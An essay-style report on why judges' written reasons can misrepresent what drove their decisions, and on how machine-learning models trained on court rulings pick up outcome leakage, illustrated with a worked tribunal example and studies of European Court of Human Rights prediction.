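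In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor who had to use their last challenge on one of two potential jurors. The defendant was Black. The first juror was familiar with police misconduct and the second was sceptical about statistics, so a prosecutor could reasonably object to either. For some participants, the first juror was Black and the second white, and for others the races were reversed. Participants removed the first juror 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. They removed the second juror 47% of the time when he was Black and 23% when he was white.

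Participants rarely mentioned race, and 96% said their most important reason was either the first juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the second juror's doubts about statistics. Both facts were true and were sensible concerns for a prosecutor. The effect of race is visible only when the two versions are compared, and a court sees only one. A judge who questioned any one of these participants would have heard a good reason and had no way to know whether it would have seemed as important if the juror had been white.

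This experiment can't separate people who knew that race had influenced them and hid it from people who didn't know. Sommers and Norton thought both were possible. They suggested that people can give convincing explanations without being aware of what influenced them, and that lawyers who deliberately considered race would be unlikely to admit it. The participants had no real trial to win, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a courtroom.

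Real prosecutors have offered weaker reasons. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal organisation, reviewed hundreds of court documents in eight Southern states and interviewed more than 100 African Americans whom lawyers had excluded from juries. According to NYU School of Law's *A Challenge to Peremptories*, prosecutors had removed people for "low intelligence", for seeming "arrogant" and for the way they walked. Someone might invent reasons like these, but without a matching white juror we can't tell whether the prosecutor did so in any single case.

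In these examples the decider should have ignored the missing influence, but judges also leave out legitimate influences. China's Supreme People's Court forbids lower courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a ruling, apart from a small set of official "Guiding Cases", and in surveys most Chinese judges have described precedent as marginal at most. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, analysed the 48 Chinese judges who took part in the war crimes experiment. Of those who received the strongest precedent for the defence, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the other two precedents. The judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on the statute, and 68% opened the precedent first, but only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

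The 60% figure may be partly due to chance, because only about ten judges received the strongest precedent and the effect was barely detectable in the seven countries together. The reading times don't depend on that comparison, and they show that judges paid attention to a source most of them then left out of their written reasons. Someone who relied on the written reasons alone would underestimate the influence of precedent in Chinese law and might overestimate it in American law, since the American judges in the experiment cited precedent often but it had no measurable effect on their decisions. In each country, the reasons followed local conventions for what a ruling should contain.

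### What people can report about themselves

Psychologists have found that people often can't accurately explain their decisions, even when they have nothing to hide. A promise of confidentiality might persuade judges to reveal reasons they were hiding, but it may not be enough to get an accurate account.

The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by picking a plausible cause.

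Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, dispute what the stocking experiment shows. They argue that shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and kept preferring the latest one unless it seemed worse. On that account, position affected the choice only by setting the order of comparison, and a shopper who said "this one seemed better made" was correctly reporting the comparison. Some judges can be defended in the same way. If a defendant's remorse makes the prosecution's argument look weaker, a judge who writes that the argument was weak is accurately reporting the last step in the decision without knowing that remorse influenced it. This would fit the coherence effects that Holyoak and Simon found in students.

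*Choice blindness* is a more dramatic demonstration. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap it for the rejected one. People missed roughly three-quarters of the swaps and went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have caused their choice. However, the participants had been tricked, and the choice was quick and unimportant to them. The experiment shows that people can sincerely give an explanation unconnected to their decision, but not that they usually do.

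Another approach is to ignore what deciders say and look for a rule that reproduces their decisions. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Mandeep Dhami, 2003) did this for bail hearings in two London courts. Magistrates are supposed to consider many things together, including the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence and the defendant's record and ties to the community. Dhami found that a much simpler rule predicted their decisions better than a model that weighed all the information. In one court, the rule was a series of questions, starting with whether the prosecution had opposed bail or requested conditions, then whether a previous court had restricted bail, then whether the police had. The rule predicted a restrictive decision if any answer was yes, and unconditional bail otherwise.

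Dhami concluded that the magistrates were "passing the buck", but a rule can predict a decision without describing how anyone made it. Prosecutors and police also look at the offence and the defendant's record, so magistrates who weighed these carefully would often agree with the prosecutors and police. Because Dhami observed real hearings and couldn't vary the facts, the study can't fully separate deference from agreement. It does show that someone could predict most of the decisions without the considerations magistrates are supposed to weigh.

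### "It won't write"

In reply, judges often describe reaching a tentative decision and then finding, as they write the opinion, that no acceptable argument supports it. Their phrase for this is "it won't write". *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) collects several accounts, including one by Judge Alvin Rubin, who thought most judges had had the experience. Judge Richard Posner suggested a possible explanation: reasoning that seems sound in the head can look "half-baked" on paper because the writer starts to imagine how readers will react.

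If this is right, reasons can influence a decision even when it didn't start with them. A judge may begin with a hunch in favour of the tenant, fail to find support for it, and rule for the landlord. The reasons in that ruling would be an honest account of why the tenant lost.

These accounts are limited because they rely on judges' memories. We rarely see the failed drafts, since an archive contains only the opinions judges managed to write. A judge who gets stuck can also keep the verdict and look for another argument. In Liu and Li's war crimes experiment, the judges who reversed Horvat's conviction did so by at least three legal routes.

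Experiments that change when people write provide better evidence. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), Chinese judges read a case, and some of them also received information meant to make them dislike the defendant. Liu required some judges to write their reasons before deciding and let others decide straight away. The information had significantly less effect on the judges who wrote first. In a second study, making judges wait and deliberate before deciding had a similar effect. This suggests that part of the benefit of writing comes from slowing down, although it doesn't rule out a further benefit from having to find an argument.

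Liu's result seems to conflict with the experiments in which judges wrote reasons and were still swayed by sympathy. When the judges wrote their reasons may explain the difference. Spamann and Klöhn's judges knew from the start that they would have to give brief reasons, but they could make up their minds before writing them. Liu's judges had to write before they decided.

Research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to somebody, supports the same conclusion. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't have to justify their conclusions gave too much weight to whatever they read first. The effect disappeared when Tetlock told people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their conclusions, but it remained when he told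 them only afterwards, because they had already interpreted the evidence.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider literature in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only when people know, before they commit themselves, that they will answer to an audience that is well informed and interested in accuracy, and whose opinion they don't know. People who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence. A trial judge who knows the views of the appeals court may therefore write better-defended reasons without having considered the case with a more open mind.

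Having to write reasons can also change the decision, and not everyone would call the change an improvement. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four experiments, with plans publicly registered in advance, focusing on "hard cases", where the formal legal rule points one way and fairness in the particular dispute points the other. Participants who had to give written reasons were more inclined to follow the rule. Someone who thinks judges should apply the rules will see this as a benefit. But a rule is easier to cite than a sense that the result would be unfair, so writing may push people towards whatever they can most easily defend.

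Oldfather raises a related worry about *verbal overshadowing*, in which putting something into words makes people worse at judging it. In the best-known example, people who described a robber's face were then less able to pick him out of a line-up. Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated that experiment in many laboratories for a *Registered Replication Report*. Describing the face reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points when people wrote the description shortly before the line-up, but by only about 4 when they wrote it earlier. Nobody has shown how far this finding about faces applies to rulings. Oldfather expects the danger to be greatest in decisions that depend on complicated facts and hard-to-express impressions, such as whether a witness seemed truthful, but thinks that writing usually helps or at least does no harm.

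### When the reasons can still change the verdict

The value of a written reason can depend heavily on how it came about. If a judge writes before settling on a result, and would change the result if the argument failed, the reasons could have affected the decision, though they may still omit the hunch that made one argument attractive. If the judge has already committed to a verdict, writing is more likely to be a search for support. The same is true for a grader who settles on a mark by overall impression and then turns to the marking criteria.

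How much freedom the law leaves also matters. Katz found that sympathy had less influence when participants had to follow the plain meaning of a rule than when they considered its purpose or the best policy. With fewer acceptable arguments to choose from, it is harder to find one for the result you want. This may partly explain why sympathy had no visible effect in the car accident case but had one in some of the more open-ended cases, though those experiments differ in many other ways. Where the law is unclear, a judge can usually write a respectable opinion for either side, so a respectable opinion is poor evidence that its arguments decided the case.

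The constraint also weakens if someone else does the writing. In a third study, Liu examined a form of delegation similar to judges handing opinions to law clerks, and found that it reinforced judges' biases. A clerk or a decision writer at the Social Security Administration can discover that an argument doesn't work, but the judge, who would have to change the verdict, hasn't run into the problem. The clerk may instead find a better argument for the original result.

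One court in Shenzhen has taken this separation further. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, report that judges there make an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text before giving their final ruling. A judge could still find the draft unconvincing and change the decision. But the "it won't write" check depends on the judge struggling to produce an argument, and a system that readily supplies one for whichever result the judge has entered removes most of that struggle.

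## What a model learns when the description depends on the decision

A model trained on rulings learns about two things at once: how judges decide cases, and how they describe cases they have already decided. Four variables help to keep these apart:

- *S* is the situation.
- *U* covers influences on the decision that no record mentions, such as sympathy for one party.
- *D* is the decision. It equals 1 if the claim succeeds and 0 if it fails.
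- *R* is the record, the text that the judge writes and the model reads.

*S* and *U* together produce *D*. The judge then writes *R* knowing both *S* and *D*. (*U* might also colour the writing directly, but leaving that out keeps things simple.)

Someone who wants to know how judges decide is after P(*D* | *S*, *U*), the probability of each decision given the situation and the unrecorded influences. An archive of rulings contains only pairs of *R* and *D*, so a model trained on it estimates P(*D* | *R*), the probability of each decision given the text. Bayes' rule shows what goes into that estimate:

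P(*D* = 1 | *R*) / P(*D* = 0 | *R*) = [P(*D* = 1) / P(*D* = 0)] × [P(*R* | *D* = 1) / P(*R* | *D* = 0)]

The odds that a claim succeeded, after reading the text, are the odds before reading it multiplied by how many times as often judges write such a text about a successful claim as about a failed one. Texts that describe a serious injury might be more common among successful claims because judges favour people with serious injuries, or because judges who have decided for a claimant describe the injury as serious.

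Suppose a text consists of an accurate statement of the situation, *s*, and a choice of wording, *w*. The odds then split into a judging ratio and a writing ratio:

P(*D* = 1 | *s*, *w*) / P(*D* = 0 | *s*, *w*) = [P(*D* = 1 | *s*) / P(*D* = 0 | *s*)] × [P(*w* | *s*, *D* = 1) / P(*w* | *s*, *D* = 0)]

The judging ratio reflects how judges decide cases like this one, averaged over the unrecorded influences. The writing ratio reflects how differently they word the same situation after a success and after a failure. If someone who didn't know the verdict chose the words, the writing ratio would be 1 and wouldn't affect the odds. If cases like this succeed three times as often as they fail, and judges use this wording four times as often after a success, the odds of success are 12 to 1. The odds are the same if such cases succeed and fail equally often and judges use the wording twelve times as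 often after a success.

Rulings don't separate their accurate part from the rest. In *Moffatt*, for example, the words "relying on" belonged to both. A researcher who could separate the two parts could ignore the wording and estimate the judging ratio alone.

### A worked example

A hypothetical tribunal hears injury claims. Half the claimants are sympathetic, and judges grant 80% of their claims but only 30% of the others. Officially, the verdict depends on whether the claimant was injured, but in practice injury has no effect on it. Each claimant has a 50% chance of being injured, whether or not they are sympathetic. After deciding, the judge writes the ruling and calls the injury "credible" in 90% of successful claims and 10% of failed ones.

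Out of 1,000 claims, 400 of the 500 sympathetic claimants succeed and so do 150 of the other 500. That makes 550 successes and 450 failures, which produce these rulings:

| | Judge calls the injury "credible" | Judge does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim succeeds | 495 | 55 | 550 |
| Claim fails | 45 | 405 | 450 |

A model trained on the rulings learns to predict success whenever the word "credible" appears. It correctly predicts 495 successes and 405 failures, or 90% of the claims.

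If we give the same model neutral descriptions, for instance from a doctor who examined every claimant before the hearing, it predicts success for the 500 people who were really injured, and 275 of them succeed. It predicts failure for the other 500, and 225 of them fail. It is right 50% of the time, less than the 55% it would get by always predicting success.

A model given only whether each claimant was sympathetic would do much better, with an accuracy of 75%. It would correctly predict the outcomes of the 400 sympathetic people who succeed and the 350 unsympathetic people who fail.

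The model trained on rulings has learned that people with credible injuries win. This is the official rule, and the judges would say they follow it, but they actually decide out of sympathy. The model is therefore wrong about how these judges decide, though some people might prefer a machine that follows the official rule to judges who don't.

Adding the real cause to the text wouldn't fix this. Suppose every ruling also stated whether the claimant was sympathetic. Where the judge wrote "credible", 97% of sympathetic claimants and 79% of unsympathetic ones won. Where the judge didn't, 31% of sympathetic claimants and 5% of unsympathetic ones won. The best guess of who won still depends only on the word "credible", so accuracy stays at 90%, and a developer who looked only at accuracy could conclude that sympathy hardly matters.

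More rulings wouldn't help either, because a very different tribunal could produce the same four numbers as the table above. In this second tribunal, 540 of every 1,000 claimants would really be injured. Its judges would grant 92% of claims from injured people and 12% of claims from everyone else, and would always describe the injury accurately. A model trained on its archive would be identical to one trained on the first tribunal's, but in the second tribunal it would be an excellent guide to how judges treat injuries. With a million more rulings, a researcher could estimate the four numbers more precisely but still couldn't tell which tribunal had produced them. That would take a different kind of evidence, such as a description written before the decision.

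### Accuracy that is too high

The 90% score in the example should make a developer suspicious. Even a model with access to everything that influenced the judges could not score above 75%, because the rest is chance.

More generally, anyone predicting from the decider's own inputs does best by guessing the more likely decision for each combination of *S* and *U*. The highest expected accuracy is then the average, over all cases, of the larger of P(*D* = 1 | *S*, *U*) and P(*D* = 0 | *S*, *U*). If a model does better than that on a large test, some of its information must have come from the decision itself.

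The ceiling is hard to know outside invented examples, and the rate at which two judges agree is too low an estimate of it. In the example, two judges who decided every claim independently would agree only 63% of the time, but a model that accounted for sympathy would be right 75% of the time. A model can therefore exceed the agreement rate without any leakage.

The ceiling is much clearer in one well-known dataset. Crowd workers received a caption such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Models then had to classify each sentence as one of these three kinds. The answer depends on how the sentence relates to the caption, so a model that never sees the caption should do little better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts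 in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple model on the workers' sentences alone, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. The workers knew the answer before they wrote, and that affected their wording. False sentences often contained "nobody" or "no", and sentences that might be true tended to be longer.

Hospital records show the same warning sign. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used billing codes from 180,640 patients to predict which of them would die in hospital. Staff finalised the codes only after each patient had left or died. About 98% of the time, a simple statistical model using only these codes ranked a patient who died above one who survived. It did better than published models that also used many other details from the same patients' records. Some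 of its strongest predictors were codes for brain death and palliative care, which come too late to be useful.

Another, less obvious clue was the code for a minor scratch to the eye, which was among the most important predictors in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that this code indicates survival because doctors have time to document small problems when a patient is stable. Omissions from a judge's ruling can likewise indicate who won. However, some codes describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which doctors would have known about when the patient arrived. The study doesn't show how accurate the models would be with only those codes.

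### When the described facts matter somewhat

The tribunal in the example is an extreme case, because real judges do pay attention to injuries. Suppose judges grant 90% of claims from sympathetic people with a real injury and 70% from sympathetic people without one. For unsympathetic people, the figures are 40% and 20%. The averages are still 80% and 30%, but a real injury now raises anyone's chances by 20 percentage points.

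If the judges still write "credible" after 90% of successes and 10% of failures, regardless of the truth, the archive doesn't change, so the model is the same and still scores 90% on rulings. But it now scores 60% on the doctor's neutral descriptions, because 325 of the 500 injured people succeed and 275 of the 500 uninjured people fail.

Next, suppose that a random half of the rulings describe the injury accurately, while judges write the other half to fit the verdict, as before. The model now scores 75% on rulings, the average of 60% on the accurate half and 90% on the rest.

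| | Injury has no effect; all rulings fit the verdict | Injury has some effect; all rulings fit the verdict | Injury has some effect; half the rulings are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on rulings | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy on neutral descriptions | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Ceiling, knowing both sympathy and injury | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last column is probably the most realistic case, and its leakage is the hardest to detect. The model's accuracy no longer exceeds the ceiling, which would be evidence of leakage, but a score below the ceiling doesn't rule leakage out. The model correctly learns that injuries help claimants, but it greatly exaggerates the effect. Claims succeed in 79% of the rulings that call the injury credible and in 29% of the others, a gap of 50 points when the real effect is 20 points.

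### Predicting a cause from its effect

The machine-learning paper *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) studies a simpler version of this problem, with one cause and one effect. It calls prediction from cause to effect *causal* and prediction from effect to cause *anticausal*. Reading handwriting is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the paper, and the model infers the intention from the marks.

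Anticausal prediction is fine when you want to know the cause. A program that sorts old rulings by who won can use every trace of the verdict in the text. But it is a mistake to treat the same program as a model of how judges reach verdicts, because it has learned to infer the verdict from text that did not exist when the judge decided.

The direction also matters when the success rate changes. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the way a cause produces its effect usually stays the same when the cause becomes more or less common. At the tribunal, this means judges keep their writing habits even if they start granting fewer claims. Suppose the success rate falls from 55% to 20%. Out of 1,000 claims, the judges would write "credible" about 180 successes and 80 failures, so a "credible" injury would indicate a 69% chance of success. A model trained before the change would still estimate 92%.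 A developer who knows the new success rate can correct the estimate with Bayes' rule.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking whether the text or the label came first. If someone decides to complain and then writes a message, the intention caused the text, but if a stranger later reads the message and labels it a complaint, the text caused the label. The two datasets could look identical. The paper also reviews about 30 published results on adapting models to new kinds of text and finds them consistent with its prediction that this is easier when the text came first. It recommends that anyone who collects text data record the direction, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats this advice.

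The events in a ruling helped to cause the decision, and the decision helped to cause the description of those events. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) offers a method for learning from causes and effects together, as a doctor might diagnose lung disease from both smoking and a cough. But the method requires the researcher to know in advance which inputs are causes and which are effects, and a single sentence in a ruling can be both.

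The data alone can't show which correlations are misleading. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers restaurant reviews in which "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with a positive verdict. A reader knows that replacing "pizza" with another food usually wouldn't change the verdict, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would. The statistics don't contain that knowledge, and Eisenstein argues that nobody can define a misleading correlation without it.

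A developer who assumes the wrong causal direction can also choose the wrong fix. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied how to stop a model from relying on a feature that shouldn't matter, such as a film's genre when the model is predicting its rating. If the rating caused the text, then among films with the same rating, the model's predictions should have the same distribution in every genre. If the text caused the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the irrelevant feature, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of that feature, without grouping examples by label. These two requirements usually conflict, and imposing the wrong one can discard useful information or fail to solve the problem. Rulings don't exactly match either causal structure, so a developer can't adopt either requirement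 as it stands.

### Four different faults

A model trained on records written by the person who decided can go wrong if the records reveal the outcome, if they omit influences on the decision, if the writer changes, or if some cases never produce a record. People often confuse these faults because each can make a model perform worse in use than in testing. Several can occur together, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

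**Outcome leakage** occurs when *R* depends on *D*. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage generally as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. *Label leakage unmasked*, which examines models for autism screening, describes leaked inputs as derived from the target or "causally downstream" of it. Checking time order helps find leaks but can miss some, because *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* warns that information from before the label was known can also leak it. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis may start antibiotics before anyone records the diagnosis, and the prescription then reveals it. A judge's notes from halfway through a case can leak the decision in the same way.

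Leakage is common well beyond law. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Another predicted civil wars with near-perfect accuracy because its inputs included stand-ins for civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly than this report does, to include some cases where the test data don't represent the population of interest. What it means to call a dataset free of leakage therefore depends on the definition used.

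**Missing influences**, the contents of *U*, limit accuracy even when an impartial person writes the description before the decision. Chen (2018), in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law*, reports that in the three months before a presidential election, US federal appeals judges were five to six percentage points more likely to dissent, compared with an average dissent rate of 8%, and about five points less likely to uphold lower courts' decisions. Judges are unlikely to cite the election calendar as a reason. Chen points out that a model would have to include such factors to predict decisions well, so higher accuracy is not always a good thing.

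Missing influences reduce accuracy, while leakage raises it on archived rulings, so each can mask the other's effect. In the last version of the tribunal, losing information about sympathy reduces the best possible accuracy from 75% to 60%, and leakage restores it to 75%. A developer who removed the leakage would see accuracy fall and might think the fix had damaged the model. Kapoor and colleagues likewise attribute the low accuracy of genuine court forecasts partly to context missing from the documents and to differences between judges.

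**A change of writer** occurs when a model is used on descriptions by people whose writing habits differ from those of the people who wrote its training data. Suppose another tribunal decides claims in exactly the same way, but its judges write "credible" after 60% of successes and 40% of failures. The original model's accuracy on their rulings would be 60%. A change of writer can also cause errors without leakage. A model trained on summaries by court staff may misread a lawyer's brief, even if both writers finished before the decision.

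*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) measured the effect by giving language models the same instructions as the crowd workers who wrote sentences about captions. A classifier trained only on GPT-4's sentences, without the captions, was right 96% of the time on other sentences by GPT-4 and 65% of the time on sentences by people. A classifier trained on people's sentences was right 72% of the time on people's sentences and 88% of the time on GPT-4's. GPT-4's sentences seem to contain many of the same patterns as the workers' sentences, but more consistently. A good score on a new writer's text is therefore weak evidence that leakage is absent, because the new writer may give the answer away in the same way.

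Cases that never produce a record are missing from both training and testing. Suppose companies settle with every sympathetic claimant because they expect to lose. The archive would then contain only unsympathetic claimants, 30% of whom win, and a model would learn that claims usually fail. It would greatly underestimate the chances of a sympathetic claimant who refused to settle, even if every ruling in the archive were neutral.

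Statisticians study a closely related problem called *selective labels*. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) represents this as an outcome that researchers observe only when the decision *D* = 1. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve. Researchers still know the judge's decision when bail is refused, whereas a settled dispute has no decision to learn from.

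The difficulty is worst for cases that seem obvious to experts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if every judge would refuse bail to a certain kind of defendant, no such defendant appears among the labelled cases, and the model can only extrapolate from other kinds. An archive of rulings has a similar gap where disputes were so clear that both sides settled.

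Missing cases are harder to correct for when the records also leave out things that influenced the decision. A researcher could compare released and jailed defendants with the same recorded details if judges saw only what the data contain, but a judge may have released one and jailed the other because of something nobody wrote down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data then narrow the answer only to a range. A single answer requires further assumptions, including that, among people with the same recorded details, the missing outcomes are no different from the observed ones.

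## Court rulings: how much accuracy comes from facts written afterwards

Scholars were already arguing about outcome leakage in the 1950s, though not under that name. In *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (1957), the political scientist Fred Kort studied cases in which a convicted person claimed to have been wrongly denied a lawyer. He used some of the cases to give each relevant fact a numerical weight, then added up the weights in other cases to predict who would win. He took the facts from the US Supreme Court's own opinions. A year later, the economist Franklin Fisher objected that nobody knows in advance which facts the Court will accept. Using Kort's formula on a pending case would require the opinion, which also gives the result.

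Jeffrey Segal partly avoided this problem in *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically* (1984), a study of police searches, by taking the facts from the lower courts' rulings. The lower-court judges also wrote their descriptions after deciding, so they may well have slanted them towards their own verdicts. But they wrote them before the Supreme Court ruled, so its decision couldn't have influenced them.

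### The court's own facts as a stand-in

Once courts began putting thousands of rulings online, researchers could feed the text into a model, and most went back to using the deciding court's account. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) is an early and influential example. It covers 584 cases, of which 250 were about torture and inhuman treatment, 80 about fair trials and 254 about private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

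They counted common words and short phrases in each section of the rulings except the one that announces the outcome, and grouped phrases that occur in similar contexts into topics. Then they trained a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the weighted combination of features that best separates two groups. Using only the section on the circumstances of the case, the SVM was right 76% of the time on average. Adding the topics raised this to 79%, the figure newspapers reported.

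Some of that accuracy came from the most direct kind of leakage, because the training text still included arguments by the court that referred to the outcome, according to Medvedeva and colleagues. An earlier study by three of them corrected this and averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Aletras and colleagues wanted to predict outcomes from applications and briefs but had no access to them, so they used the published rulings as a proxy. They acknowledged that the court chooses which facts to include, so its account may be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They gave three reasons to think the problem was limited, and Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) disputed all of them in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*.

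The first reason was that the court in Strasbourg has little power to investigate facts and mostly relies on national courts that have already heard and dismissed the complaint. Pasquale and Cashwell replied that this doesn't show how much the reliance helps. The argument still has some force, because a national court that rejected a complaint would probably describe events in the state's favour whether or not the applicant later won in Strasbourg. Passages copied from its ruling shouldn't reveal the later result, although the Strasbourg court's choice of which passages to copy might.

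Aletras and colleagues also argued that the court cannot admit bias, so it has to describe the facts neutrally and is unlikely to omit crucial events. Pasquale and Cashwell see this as a reason for more suspicion, since a court that can't admit a bias has to conceal it. But leakage doesn't require bias, since even a neutral court leaves out facts that its decision made irrelevant.

Finally, the parties seldom dispute the facts in the ruling, only the legal meaning of those facts. Pasquale and Cashwell answered that what matters is how the parties described the facts before the court wrote its version. Both sides may accept a summary as accurate even though neither would have written it that way.

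Pasquale and Cashwell compared predicting rulings from facts written afterwards to "predicting" whether a judge ate cereal yesterday from a nutritional report on what was on the judge's plate at breakfast. The comparison is a fair criticism of the word "predict", but it goes too far if it implies that the facts section contains only the verdict, because the section describes real events that influenced the court.

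The dispute also affects what we can learn about judges from the study. The SVM did worse with the section on legal arguments (62%) than with the facts. Aletras and colleagues cautiously took this as support for legal realism, since it suggests that judges respond more to the facts than to the law. But the facts section would also predict the outcome well if judges decided purely on legal grounds and then selected facts that supported the decision. The weak result for legal arguments is also hard to interpret because 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. Aletras and colleagues attribute the gaps to the court having declared those applications inadmissible, which counts as no violation. However, only 292 cases ended without a violation, so at least 68 of the missing sections must have some other cause.

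### The same cases before and after the decision

Medvedeva and colleagues measured the size of the effect, which these arguments could not settle. They found two descriptions of each case, the court's early summary for the government and the facts published with the decision. They trained some models on the earlier descriptions and others on the later ones. Each model classified cases by whether the court found at least one violation. The researchers trained each model on cases from 2000 up to a certain year and tested it on the following year's cases.

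They used an SVM, which counted phrases of one to five words, and two neural networks, H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, which had already learned general patterns of language from large collections of text. The models are compared by macro F-score. For each answer ("violation" and "no violation"), this score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases with that outcome it finds. It then averages the results for the two answers. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always answered "violation" would have scored about 0.37 in 2019.

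| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 640 | 976 | 1,386 | 1,806 | 2,264 |
| Test cases | 447 | 503 | 519 | 540 | 509 |
| SVM, earlier description | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| SVM, later description | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| H-BERT, earlier description | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| H-BERT, later description | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
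| LEGAL-BERT, earlier description | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| LEGAL-BERT, later description | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The most widely quoted result, H-BERT's 0.92 against 0.64 for 2019, is also one of the two largest gaps in the table. H-BERT's gap was between 0.16 and 0.18 from 2016 to 2018, and the SVM's never exceeded 0.14 in any year. With about 500 test cases a year, even these smaller gaps are too large and too consistent to be chance.

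Plain accuracy shows more directly how much the later description contributes. In 2019 the court found a violation in 58% of the test cases, so a model that always predicted a violation would be right 58% of the time. H-BERT was right 65% of the time with descriptions that existed before the decision and 92% with descriptions published alongside it, an advantage of 7 and 34 percentage points over that baseline. About four-fifths of the 34-point advantage therefore depended on having the later text. For the SVM, whose accuracy rose from 67% to 79%, the share was a little over half.

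The neural networks clearly beat the SVM on the later descriptions in every year except 2020, but they did no better on the earlier ones. Scores on published rulings alone would therefore have shown a large improvement in recovering decisions, even though the more powerful models were no better at forecasting them for people with pending cases.

In 2020, however, scores on the later descriptions fell sharply to between 0.56 and 0.62, and H-BERT did slightly better with the earlier ones. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for an explanation but found none. The length and vocabulary of the texts and the mix of countries were similar to previous years. The court had decided only 4% fewer cases than in 2019 and had adopted no new policies, and the cases had begun too early for the pandemic to affect them.

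In 2020, with the later descriptions, H-BERT correctly classified 92% of the cases without a violation but only 38% of those with one. In 2019 it had classified over 90% of both correctly. So many 2020 rulings that found a violation must have resembled, in the features the model used, earlier documents that found none. A change in the court's drafting habits could produce this pattern if the model relied on the old habits. But that is speculation, and Medvedeva and colleagues report that the format of the rulings stayed the same.

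### What the gap contains

The difference in length does not seem to explain the gap, although the later descriptions average about 2,000 words and the earlier ones 1,800. Medvedeva and colleagues cut text from the middle of each later description until it was about as long as the earlier one. The SVM's scores for 2018, 2019 and 2020 were then 0.77, 0.83 and 0.61, almost the same as before or slightly better. They concluded that the ruling affects how the court words the facts.

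The test rules out length, but it doesn't show that leakage explains the rest. The earlier summary gives only the applicant's version of events. By the time of the ruling, the government has replied and the court has examined the case, so the later description also includes the state's side. A prisoner may complain of having had no medical treatment, and the government may then produce the hospital records. A model that learns about those records will predict better for a legitimate reason. Several years may also have passed, and national courts may have reopened the case or awarded compensation in the meantime. Shortening the later description to 1,800 words removes some of this information but leaves much of it.

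Medvedeva and colleagues acknowledge this difference and see signs of it in their results. With the earlier descriptions, the models did better on cases with a violation than on cases without one, as you would expect if every summary favours the applicant. In 2019, for example, the SVM scored 0.73 on violations and 0.57 on the rest. Part of that gap arises because this type of score tends to be higher for the more common outcome.

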